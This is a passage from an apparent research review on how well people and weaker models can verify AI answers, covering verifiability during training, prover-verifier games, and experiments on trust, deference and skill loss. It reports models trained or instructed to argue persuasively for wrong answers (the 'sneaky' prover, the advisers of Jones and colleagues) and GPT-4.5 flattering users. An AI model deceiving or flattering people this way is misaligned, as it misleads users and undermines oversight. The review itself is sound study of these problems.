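| FP (false positive) | Wrong | Accepted | 4 | 0% |
| TN (true negative) | Wrong | Rejected | 6 | 0% |
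| FN (false negative) | Right | Rejected | 10 | 100% |
| TP (true positive) | Right | Accepted | 80 | 100% |

The rater is correct 90% of the time, but v_bal is ¼ × (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, the same as for a coin toss. Averaging the scores for right and wrong answers would be enough to reveal this problem. Splitting further by first verdict gives more weight to cases where the rater needed help. But a single average can still hide a change in response bias, because a gain on right answers can cancel a loss on wrong ones.

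### Verifiability during training

Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through four stages of training, with GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as raters. The first stage is the base model, which has learned only to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example responses, and preference training teaches it to favour responses that people or other judges preferred. The fourth stage is the released model.

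The tests were GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH500 (competition problems), and MMLU and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects). The table averages the published results for both models on all four tests, with equal weight for the two cells for right answers and equal weight for the two cells for wrong answers.

| Stage | Model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | v_bal |
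|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26% | 55% | 72% | 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44% | 69% | 73% | 0.71 |
| Preference training | 53% | 76% | 69% | 0.73 |
| Released model | 54% | 76% | 71% | 0.73 |

The released model had a higher v_bal than the base model in all eight combinations of model and test, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that this training leaves verifiability flat or makes it worse. But nearly all of the gain came from raters recognizing right answers much more often. They were no better at catching errors.

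After preference training, raters accepted more right answers and rejected fewer wrong ones in all eight combinations, as one would expect from training that rewards approval. The overall score fell only on GSM8K, where raters lost more on wrong answers than they gained on right ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that more fluent explanations remove clues to an error. Another possible reason is that the model had stopped making its easier mistakes, so the remaining errors were harder to catch whatever the explanation.

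### Comparing seven models

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven released models. They call the last four in the table frontier models, but the version of Qwen3 they used has only 8 billion parameters, and none of the four is among the strongest models now.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy, v_bal | MATH500: accuracy, v_bal | MMLU: accuracy, v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 75.4%, 0.760 | 32.9%, 0.765 | 56.3%, 0.654 |
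| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9%, 0.804 | 46.5%, 0.764 | 62.4%, 0.629 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 88.2%, 0.788 | 48.8%, 0.782 | 62.8%, 0.648 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.8%, 0.653 | 98.0%, 0.516 | 71.2%, 0.639 |
| Grok-4 | 92.7%, 0.627 | 78.7%, 0.765 | 71.6%, 0.539 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2%, 0.640 | 90.3%, 0.833 | 77.1%, 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9%, 0.569 | 98.5%, 0.567 | 83.3%, 0.563 |

The more accurate models mostly had lower scores, and the difference came from their wrong answers. On GSM8K, raters with the explanation caught 47–60% of the errors they had missed without it for the three weakest models, but only 7–22% for the others. Llama 4 Maverick is a clear exception on MATH500, with 90% accuracy and the highest score, so greater accuracy doesn't have to make errors harder to see.

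A better model makes fewer mistakes, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that users will accept more wrong answers overall. On GSM8K, the cell scores imply that raters would miss 7 to 13 errors per 100 answers from OLMo 2, but only 3 or 4 from DeepSeek-V3. But on MMLU, they would miss 7 to 23 from OLMo 2 and 23 to 26 from Grok-4, even though Grok-4 is more accurate.

Part of the pattern may come from how the study graded and rated the answers. On MMLU, a script marked a response wrong if it couldn't find the letter of the chosen option. If it marked some right answers wrong, the raters may have been correct to accept them. Grok-4's 72% is low enough to make that plausible. On the mathematics tests, the best models made very few errors. Each test had 200 questions, so 98.5% accuracy means three wrong answers, some of which may be due to mistakes in the answer key.

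The two conditions also differed in that raters could reason briefly when they saw only the answer, but had to reply "yes" or "no" at once when they saw the explanation. They sometimes rejected a wrong answer on its own but accepted it with its explanation. This could be because the explanation was persuasive or because they had no chance to think.

Zhu and colleagues chose these conditions because they best matched how 19 university students judged MATH500 answers with and without explanations. The students and the language models agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students were right 81% of the time with explanations and 84% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. They judged only 40 answers, too few to show whether people also find stronger models' errors harder to catch.

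### Adding outside information

If fluent explanations hide errors, rewriting them more plainly might make the errors easier to see. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations as numbered steps, in more precise language, or in simpler language, without changing the answer. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered v_bal for every model they tried. On the other tests, the effects were small or inconsistent.

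Zhu and colleagues also made a model's least confident responses sound less certain. This barely helped, and making every response sound uncertain usually worked about as well. In the earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, uncertain wording did help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but the wording matched probabilities that already separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Zhu and colleagues' confidence measures seem to have been less informative.

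Two other methods worked better because they added information. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares a response with several alternative answers, then rewrites the explanation to point out where they disagree. This raised v_bal by 0.024 to 0.083 on the two mathematics tests for all three models, but didn't reliably help with factual questions. Comparing answers may expose a wrong calculation, but it can miss a false fact that several answers repeat.

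For factual questions, oracle-rephrase breaks the explanation into separate claims and asks a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to check each one. The rewritten explanation includes a note beside any claim that the checker labels false or can't verify. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 for all three models on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models often answer confidently but wrongly. The improvement shows how much a stronger model's checks can help, but the reader now depends on those checks being right. Someone with access to a stronger model could also ask it the original question.

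### Training models to write solutions that others can check

Developers can also reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker checker can judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model on grade-school mathematics without this reward, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions.

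Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model, the prover, to play two roles against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover was rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that did. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, trained the prover against it, and then repeated the process with a new verifier that was also trained on the prover's latest misleading solutions. Unlike ordinary preference training, this method needs questions with known answers, so that the prover isn't rewarded for convincing errors in its helpful role.

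Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as the original model's, although the helpful solutions were correct much more often. The sneaky solutions became harder to judge, but that result comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues say may have been flawed. The method also depended on the gap in ability between the prover and the verifier. Training became unstable when the verifier was too small, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

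The model trained to be easier to check was less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. They try to avoid this loss by using two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator then rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the same final answer.

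In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. A single model trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got only 22.3%. The models were old and small, and the single model may also have done badly because it couldn't reason before writing its solution. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to justify a wrong answer, as the sneaky role does, so readers are protected only if they or the verifier can find the error.

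## Whether users learn from experience when to trust

A reader who can't find the errors in a single explanation might still learn over months which subjects an assistant gets wrong, much as people learn which colleague to ask about tax. Goldman thought a track record was perhaps the best evidence a novice can get. But users can only establish an assistant's track record if they find out afterwards which answers were right. Someone who asks about medicines every week for a year, but never learns whether the answers were correct, has no track record to judge the assistant by.

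People can sometimes learn whom to trust without feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, describe earlier work in which people estimated the dates of historical events and saw another person's estimates. They came to rely more on the better advisers, although nobody told them the right dates. Someone who only roughly knows when the US constitution was signed can still see that 1450 is a bad guess. But an AI assistant gives arguments for its wrong answers, which may make them seem more plausible.

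### Advisers with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues wrote 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, such as whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. They wanted hard questions, and people in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. In the experiments, participants answered all 30, rated their confidence, and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window.

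The adviser was usually an OpenAI model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the condition. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people then switched to its answer. "Feedback" means that people saw the correct answer after each conversation.

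| Experiment and adviser | Final question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, AI | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, AI | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, AI | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
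| 4, human | Participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the best test of feedback because the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record far more often than the one with the bad record (67% against 21%). Without feedback, they followed the adviser that had always been wrong slightly more often (48% against 38%), but this difference could be due to chance.

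The adviser in that experiment argued for a wrong answer in every final conversation, so a high figure is not in itself a good result. The 67% are people whom a previously reliable adviser talked out of a right answer. They had learned how reliable the adviser was, but that didn't help them notice that it was wrong this time.

The design also prevented participants from learning, without feedback, which adviser to trust by noticing how often each one disagreed with them. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows a subject well will find that a bad adviser contradicts them more often than a good one. But in the first four conversations, participants discussed two questions they had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong, so the adviser that was always right and the one that was always wrong each agreed with them twice and disagreed twice. Participants could therefore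 identify the bad adviser only from its arguments.

In the early conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback could partly tell when the adviser was wrong. They switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Yet those who had rejected more bad arguments were no more sceptical by the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

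They also conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. But in the first two experiments, nearly everyone followed the adviser anyway, so people had little room to gain trust. In the third, feedback raised reliance on the good adviser from 38% to 67%, a rise of about three times its standard error, and lowered reliance on the bad one by a similar amount. So people also seem to gain trust when they don't already follow nearly all the advice.

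### Human advisers and the advantage of truth

In the fourth experiment, some participants had another participant as their adviser, who also had to argue for an assigned answer. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. AI advisers were much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the record made no measurable difference for human advisers.

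The human advisers may have lost the benefit of their good records by explaining their answers badly. When arguing for a right answer, they made at least one false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A listener who learns that the answer was right may still think little of an adviser who defended it with false claims. That reaction is reasonable, but it favours a source that can explain any answer well, including a wrong one.

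Right answers were sometimes easier to argue for. Human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when their final answer was right and 33% when it was wrong. The AI persuaded people 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. From all four experiments, Jones and colleagues then pooled the AI conversations in which the adviser's earlier record was unrelated to whether its answer was right, and estimated how often people switched at different levels of initial confidence.

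| Participant's initial confidence | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Being right made people harder to persuade only when they were already confident. Knowledge probably explains part of this, since someone who knows why an answer is right can find the flaw in an argument against it. People reported at least 90% confidence in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Most people also turn to an assistant when they are unsure. Participants who enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not.

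These experiments probably overstate how easily an ordinary assistant misleads people. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, the questions were hard, and the models were trying to win the argument. An assistant that makes an honest mistake may defend it less skilfully or withdraw it when the user objects.

### Accurate and faulty advice on trick questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people notice errors when the assistant is right about half the time. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair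 $1.20.

Participants could consult GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half the questions. The table shows their accuracy on all questions, how often they followed advice they had asked for, and d′ calculated from those two rates. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right.

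| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Experiment 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They count every case in which a person consulted the assistant and followed its wrong answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where it gave one. But following an answer doesn't show that someone failed to think. In the first experiment, more than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong, so many would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% without AI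 to 31.5% with faulty advice, is a better measure of the harm.

Participants' confidence in their answers is harder to justify. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Those who happened to get more faulty advice were not measurably less confident. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, but they could have checked, for example by taking a few seconds to add up the prices of the bat and the ball.

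With pay and feedback, people became better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often as the control group (42% against 20%) and followed right advice slightly more often. They must have checked more of the answers themselves, because the assistant's errors were random and its record alone would only have shown that it was often wrong. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made them check more. This group also did much better than the control group without AI.

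### Saying "I don't know"

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right could also decline to answer. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, and they used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice.

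In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. The table shows the results of the fourth of the five experiments, in which every question came with a reminder of the payments. The wrong answers and average payments can be calculated from the other figures.

| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | Average payment per question |
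|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% | – |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% | – |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% | −0.5 cents |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% | −6 cents |

People with AI gave fewer right answers than people without it, so some must have missed a right answer they would have reached on their own. When money was at stake, people with AI asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still rarely said they didn't know. The results were similar when the advice appeared without their asking. Only one experiment measured confidence, which averaged 76% with AI and 30% without AI when no money was at stake.

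Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants didn't know that. Whether trusting a source is sensible depends on what a person has reason to believe about it, and most people's experience is with assistants that usually answer factual questions correctly. The researchers' own checks support this, since three stronger models often got the film questions right, except the hardest one. The experiment shows that people pass on an AI's errors without noticing them. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people would be as unwilling to say "I don't know" if the AI were usually right.

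### When deferring is reasonable

When a person and an adviser disagree on a question with two options, exactly one is right. If their errors are independent, the person should side with whichever is right more often on such questions. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people with feedback and a good adviser had just seen the adviser answer four out of four questions correctly and had learned that two of their own four confident answers were wrong. Most of them then gave up a right answer, which was reasonable on that evidence.

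The 61% who followed the bad adviser in the first experiment have a much weaker excuse. The adviser had been wrong all four times, and there were only two options, so the obvious response was to choose the other one. Its earlier arguments had convinced many people and been wrong, so even if its last argument was convincing, that was a poor reason to follow it. Participants rated the adviser unreliable, at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still followed it. This is the clearest case of bad judgement in the three studies, although it comes from 37 students who earned nothing for being right.

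Participants followed a bad adviser as readily as a good one. They got no feedback, so they had no track record to judge by, and the result mainly shows that they couldn't tell the bad adviser's arguments from the good one's. They did reject some of the bad adviser's arguments but grew no more sceptical afterwards, which was perhaps a mistake.

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". In their first experiment, people with the assistant got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people without it, even though the assistant was wrong on half of them. If people's accuracy with right and wrong advice stayed the same, access to the assistant would help whenever it was right on more than 36% of the questions. If it was right on 90%, people's accuracy would rise to 67%. Usually following the assistant could therefore be a good policy, as in the earlier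 base-rate example.

Even under a good policy, it can be a mistake not to check a particular answer. The bat-and-ball answer takes almost no effort to check, and people with a reason to check did so more often. But where a wrong answer has no penalty, as in the unpaid groups, skipping the check to save even a few seconds may be reasonable. For the film questions, participants had no quick way to check an answer within the experiment.

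### Feedback in everyday use

How much users can learn depends on what they use an assistant for. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback may come late, depend on many other causes, or never come. The table applies their distinction to some common tasks.

| Task | What the user finds out, and when | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Within seconds, whether it runs | Failures with unusual inputs |
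| Finding a shop's opening hours | On arrival | Little |
| Fixing a household appliance | Usually the same day | Whether the stated cause was right |
| Planning a diet or savings | After months or years | How much the advice contributed |
| Writing a job application | After weeks, whether it succeeded | Why it succeeded or failed |
| Explaining a drug interaction | Often never | Whether the answer or the reasons were right |
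| Explaining the cause of a war | Never, if historians still disagree | Whether the reasons were right |

Even quick feedback usually concerns the answer, not the explanation. If an assistant fixes a program but misdescribes the fault, the program still runs, and the user may conclude that the explanation was right too. Users also get feedback mainly on the advice they follow. Someone who rejects correct repair advice and calls a technician may never learn that it would have worked.

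Users learn even more slowly when errors are rare. Suppose a user checks 20 of an assistant's medical answers and finds no mistakes. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time would get all 20 right about 36% of the time, and one that is wrong 14% of the time would still do so about 5% of the time. To learn where the assistant fails, a user has to check a separate set of answers for each subject, because a good record with code is weak evidence of accuracy in medicine.

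By the time users have gathered such a record, the developer may have replaced the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, who had to switch to GPT-5. On comparable questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. But when arguing for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements more often (84% compared with 66%). Users who had learned to be wary of GPT-4.5 when it flattered them would have found flattery a much less useful warning sign with GPT-5.

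## The argument that reliance erodes the ability to check

Users who have no record of an assistant's accuracy have to check its answers themselves, so it matters whether relying on the assistant makes people worse at checking. Someone who does badly without the assistant may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may have it but not be using it, and researchers need a different test for each possibility.

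### Three ways to lose an ability

Skill loss is a decline in an ability the person once had. A pharmacist who could recall which drugs depend on CYP3A4 might be unable to after five years of asking an assistant. To show skill loss, researchers have to test the same people before and after they use an assistant. They should also test similar people who did not use one, because scores can fall with age or rise when people repeat a test.

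Before-and-after scores can miss a skill that never formed. Suppose one class has an assistant write all its recursive functions and improves from 40% to 55% on an unaided programming test over a term, while a similar class without an assistant improves from 40% to 65%. The first class hasn't lost any skill, but we can see only by comparing it with the second that it scored ten points lower than it probably would have without the assistant.

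Withheld effort means that people can check an answer but don't. For example, adults who can add up the price of a bat and a ball may still accept an assistant's wrong answer. Researchers can test for this by asking again with a reward for being right. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people who received pay and feedback rejected wrong advice about twice as often as people who didn't. They are very unlikely to have learned to add during seven questions, so many of the people without pay and feedback must have been able to check but didn't.

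Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, describe a classic experiment that shows the same pattern. Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found no food at the end of the maze until day 11, and up to then it made as many errors as rats that never got any. Once food appeared, the group's errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had been fed from the start, which shows that it had been learning the maze all along.

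If people still do badly when the reward is large, they probably lack the skill. Researchers without earlier scores could then measure how quickly people relearn it, since early learning theorists took fast relearning as a sign that some of the earlier learning remained.

### Performance and learning

Soderstrom and Bjork define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or straight afterwards. It fluctuates and is often a poor guide to learning.

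People can keep learning after their performance stops improving. In a 1929 experiment by Krueger, one group stopped studying a list of words as soon as they could recall all of it, while another group continued for the same number of trials again. The second group could already recall every word, but the extra study helped them remember more when tested up to 28 days later. People can also perform better during practice without learning more. Practising one thing repeatedly usually produces faster improvement during the session, whereas spreading the practice out usually produces better retention. Bjork (1999) warns that learners can therefore misjudge how much they have learned if they go by their performance during training.

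An assistant makes performance an even worse guide to learning, because the assistant does part of the work. A student who gets every exercise right with an assistant's help may have learned a lot or nothing. To find out, a teacher has to test the student later, without the assistant, on different problems.

### The argument and its premises

The argument that reliance erodes checking has four premises:

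1. Checking an explanation draws on the skills needed to produce one.
2. Those skills need practice, both to form and to last.
3. Ready answers displace that practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four are true, people who rely on an assistant's explanations will lose some of their ability to check them, or never develop it.

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, however. Anyone who can count to nine can check a completed Sudoku, even if they could never have solved it. A person might therefore lose the skill of producing explanations and still be able to check them. But a Sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, whereas explanations often go wrong by leaving something out. For example, an assistant might explain that grapefruit juice raises the level of fexofenadine in the blood because it blocks an enzyme in the gut. Each step follows from the last, but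 the explanation omits the transporter proteins that reverse the effect. To notice the gap, a reader has to supply part of the correct account. The premise is therefore false for errors visible in the text, such as population figures that contradict the conclusion, but much more plausible for errors of omission.

People who claim that skills need practice overlook how much we learn by reading. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, review the evidence on teaching mathematics to children aged 9 to 14. They report a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which explanations that accompanied worked examples raised mathematics attainment by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. If an assistant's explanations are good, reading them might build the skill that reliance is said to erode.

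A defender of the premise can reply that people learn more when they also do some of the work. In another meta-analysis that Hodgen and colleagues report, prompting pupils to explain the material to themselves raised their conceptual knowledge scores by 0.33 standard deviations on immediate tests, but the effect on delayed tests was −0.05 (confidence interval −0.29 to 0.19). The benefit lasted better when pupils had to apply a procedure to a new kind of problem (0.46 at first and 0.32 later). These results give the reply some support, but beginners in particular seem able to learn a good deal from explanations they did not write.

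People may also learn less from an explanation when the AI gives the answer with it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites experiments in which people judged the nutrients in meals. They learned from an AI's explanations only when the AI did not also recommend an answer, or when the explanation came after they had given their own.

Ready answers needn't displace practice if people use the time they save for something harder. A programmer who no longer looks up syntax can work on the program's design instead, which may be better practice. But people can also hand over the harder work. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites Anthropic's classification of 574,740 student conversations, in which students delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%) far more than simpler kinds of thinking. Learners therefore don't necessarily keep the demanding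 part of a task for themselves, although the classification didn't measure what these students learned or what they did with the rest of their day.

The last premise is doubtful because users have other ways to find out whether an answer is right. They can run tests on a program, consult a second source, or use a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. For many purposes, these methods are better than the user's own judgement, and someone who only needs a correct answer may lose nothing by depending on them.

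But these methods certify correctness without giving the user understanding. A proof assistant can confirm a theorem for someone who has no idea why it is true. The user also needs some skill to set up the check. Someone testing the factorial function from the earlier example has to think of trying −1 as well as positive numbers. With a formal proof, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. These methods can replace much of the checking, but they do not give the user the practice of doing it.

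### Pilots in automated cockpits

Airline pilots are a good test of the premise that skills need practice, because automation took over much of their work decades ago. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position, guides it from one point on the route to the next, and shows its progress on a map.

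The researchers switched off different systems and counted errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | System switched off | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course during arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 1 of 48 |
| Hold speed during arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 7 of 48 |
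| Hold altitude during arrival | Autopilot and flight director | 5 of 48 |
| Set the final approach course | Flight management computer | 4 of 16 |
| Recognize the point for abandoning a landing | Flight management computer | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | Flight management computer | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude despite a faulty altimeter | Failure warnings | 12 of 16 |

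With the autopilot on, pilots made no course errors, four speed errors and one altitude error during arrival, and their hand-flying was only a little worse. Their navigation was much weaker, and only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a navigation error. They could still operate the older radio equipment, but most of their serious errors came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

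Lack of practice alone can't explain the difference, because the pilots had practised neither skill much. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with all the aids off, and none practised navigating by radio beacon. Casner and colleagues conclude that well-learned hand-eye skills last without much practice, whereas cognitive skills do not. Checking an explanation is a cognitive skill, so these results support the premise for the kind of skill the argument is about.

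The instrument failures come closest to testing the ability to check. When the altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit. The other five all strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

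Automation is supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight. In one study, researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking. Thoughts unrelated to the flight made up 20% of the answers when the computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The study included so few pilots that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the correlation doesn't show that mind-wandering caused the errors. Still, the study gives little support to the hope that people will put freed attention into harder practice.

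Casner and colleagues can't show skill loss directly, because nobody had given these pilots the same test earlier in their careers. All 16 reported considerable training in radio navigation, so they had probably learned it once. A 1971 experiment they describe gives better evidence of loss. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying, and tested them again after four months. The pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly, though their hand-eye skills had held up. But that experiment measured the effect of not flying at all, whereas pilots in automated cockpits can still follow what the computer does.

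### Calculators in school mathematics

A calculator gives answers to people who are still learning to work them out themselves. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an early review of 34 studies, describes the typical design, in which one or more classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons and other classes did not. Researchers can use this comparison to look for skills that the calculator users failed to develop and the other students did develop.

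Hodgen and colleagues summarize two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Dessart (1986) and by Ellington (2003). The table gives their results for calculation skills, measured in standard deviations. A positive number means that pupils who had used calculators in lessons did better than those who had not.

| Meta-analysis | Test without calculators | Test with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart | 0.14 (57 studies) | 0.64 (29 studies) |
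| Hembree and Dessart, Grade 4 only | −0.15 (7 studies) | – |
| Ellington | −0.02 (14 studies) | 0.32 (19 studies) |

Calculators raised scores far more when pupils could use them in the test, as one would expect from the difference between performance and learning. But pupils who had learned with calculators generally calculated about as well without them as other pupils did, and perhaps slightly better. The exception was Grade 4, when children are about nine or ten and still learning much of their arithmetic. In that grade, the calculator groups did worse, by enough to move an average pupil down to about the 44th percentile.

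The effect on younger children seems to depend on how teachers use calculators. In the Calculator-Aware Number project in England, primary pupils had calculators throughout, but teachers also taught them to break numbers down in their heads and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. Ruthven's 1998 follow-up found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent and used calculators less than a comparison group. Pupils in the comparison schools had learned to treat mental arithmetic as something to do quickly or give up.

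These studies mostly tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. Ellington found too few delayed tests to draw conclusions about retention, so the results can't rule out that calculator users forget more later.

### Why the two cases differ

The argument looks strong in the pilots' results and weak in the pupils' results, partly because the machines took over different work. A calculator carries out an operation, but the pupil still has to choose the operation and make sense of the result. A flight management computer keeps track of the whole route and decides what comes next, and the pilots did these tasks badly without it. An assistant that writes a complete explanation also does the planning, so in this respect it is more like the computer than the calculator. A student who asks it only to check one step is using it more like a calculator.

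Practice also differed between the pupils and the pilots. Schools went on teaching arithmetic, with exercises and tests that made pupils use it, and teachers in the calculator-aware schools deliberately made up for the practice that calculators might have displaced. Nobody did the same for the pilots' radio navigation, so the argument's last premise was largely true of the pilots but false of many of the pupils.

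Some of the contrast may come from how the studies were designed. The pilots had spent most of their careers working with automation, while most of the pupils took a test soon after a period of teaching. Only the studies of pupils had comparison groups. A better-controlled study of pilots might therefore have found a smaller effect than the error counts suggest, and a longer study of pupils might have found a larger one.

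### Verification Learning Theory

Trattner's Verification Learning Theory, a preprint from October 2026, is a framework for working out which kind of practice protects people, if practice does. It has not been peer reviewed, and it is based on earlier research and a simulation, with no new data from people.

The theory concerns people who practise judging claims against evidence. Suppose the claim is that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only trial was in trained athletes. The right response is to withhold judgement, because the trial didn't study the people the claim is about. Trattner calls a task copyable if a person can complete it by repeating the assistant's verdict. A check-requiring task needs an answer that the verdict doesn't contain. For example, the person might have to say which change to the trial would alter the right response: studying adults who rarely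 exercise, studying younger athletes, or running it for ten weeks instead of eight. To answer, they have to check whether the people in the trial match the people in the claim.

A check, in this theory, is a real attempt to apply the relevant rule before reading the explanation. An attempt that fails still counts, and a correct answer copied from the assistant does not. With a check-requiring task, everyone who answers in earnest makes the check. With a copyable task, people check less the more reliable they think the assistant is. Trattner models their belief about its reliability as

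(κ × stated reliability + right verdicts seen) ÷ (κ + all verdicts seen)

where κ is the number of verdicts that the stated reliability counts for. Someone told that an assistant is right 90% of the time, with a κ of 10, will put its reliability at 29/30, or about 97%, after seeing 20 right verdicts in a row. Their doubt has shrunk by two-thirds, and they will check less. Trattner calls the possible result the accuracy paradox: an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one they know to be fallible.

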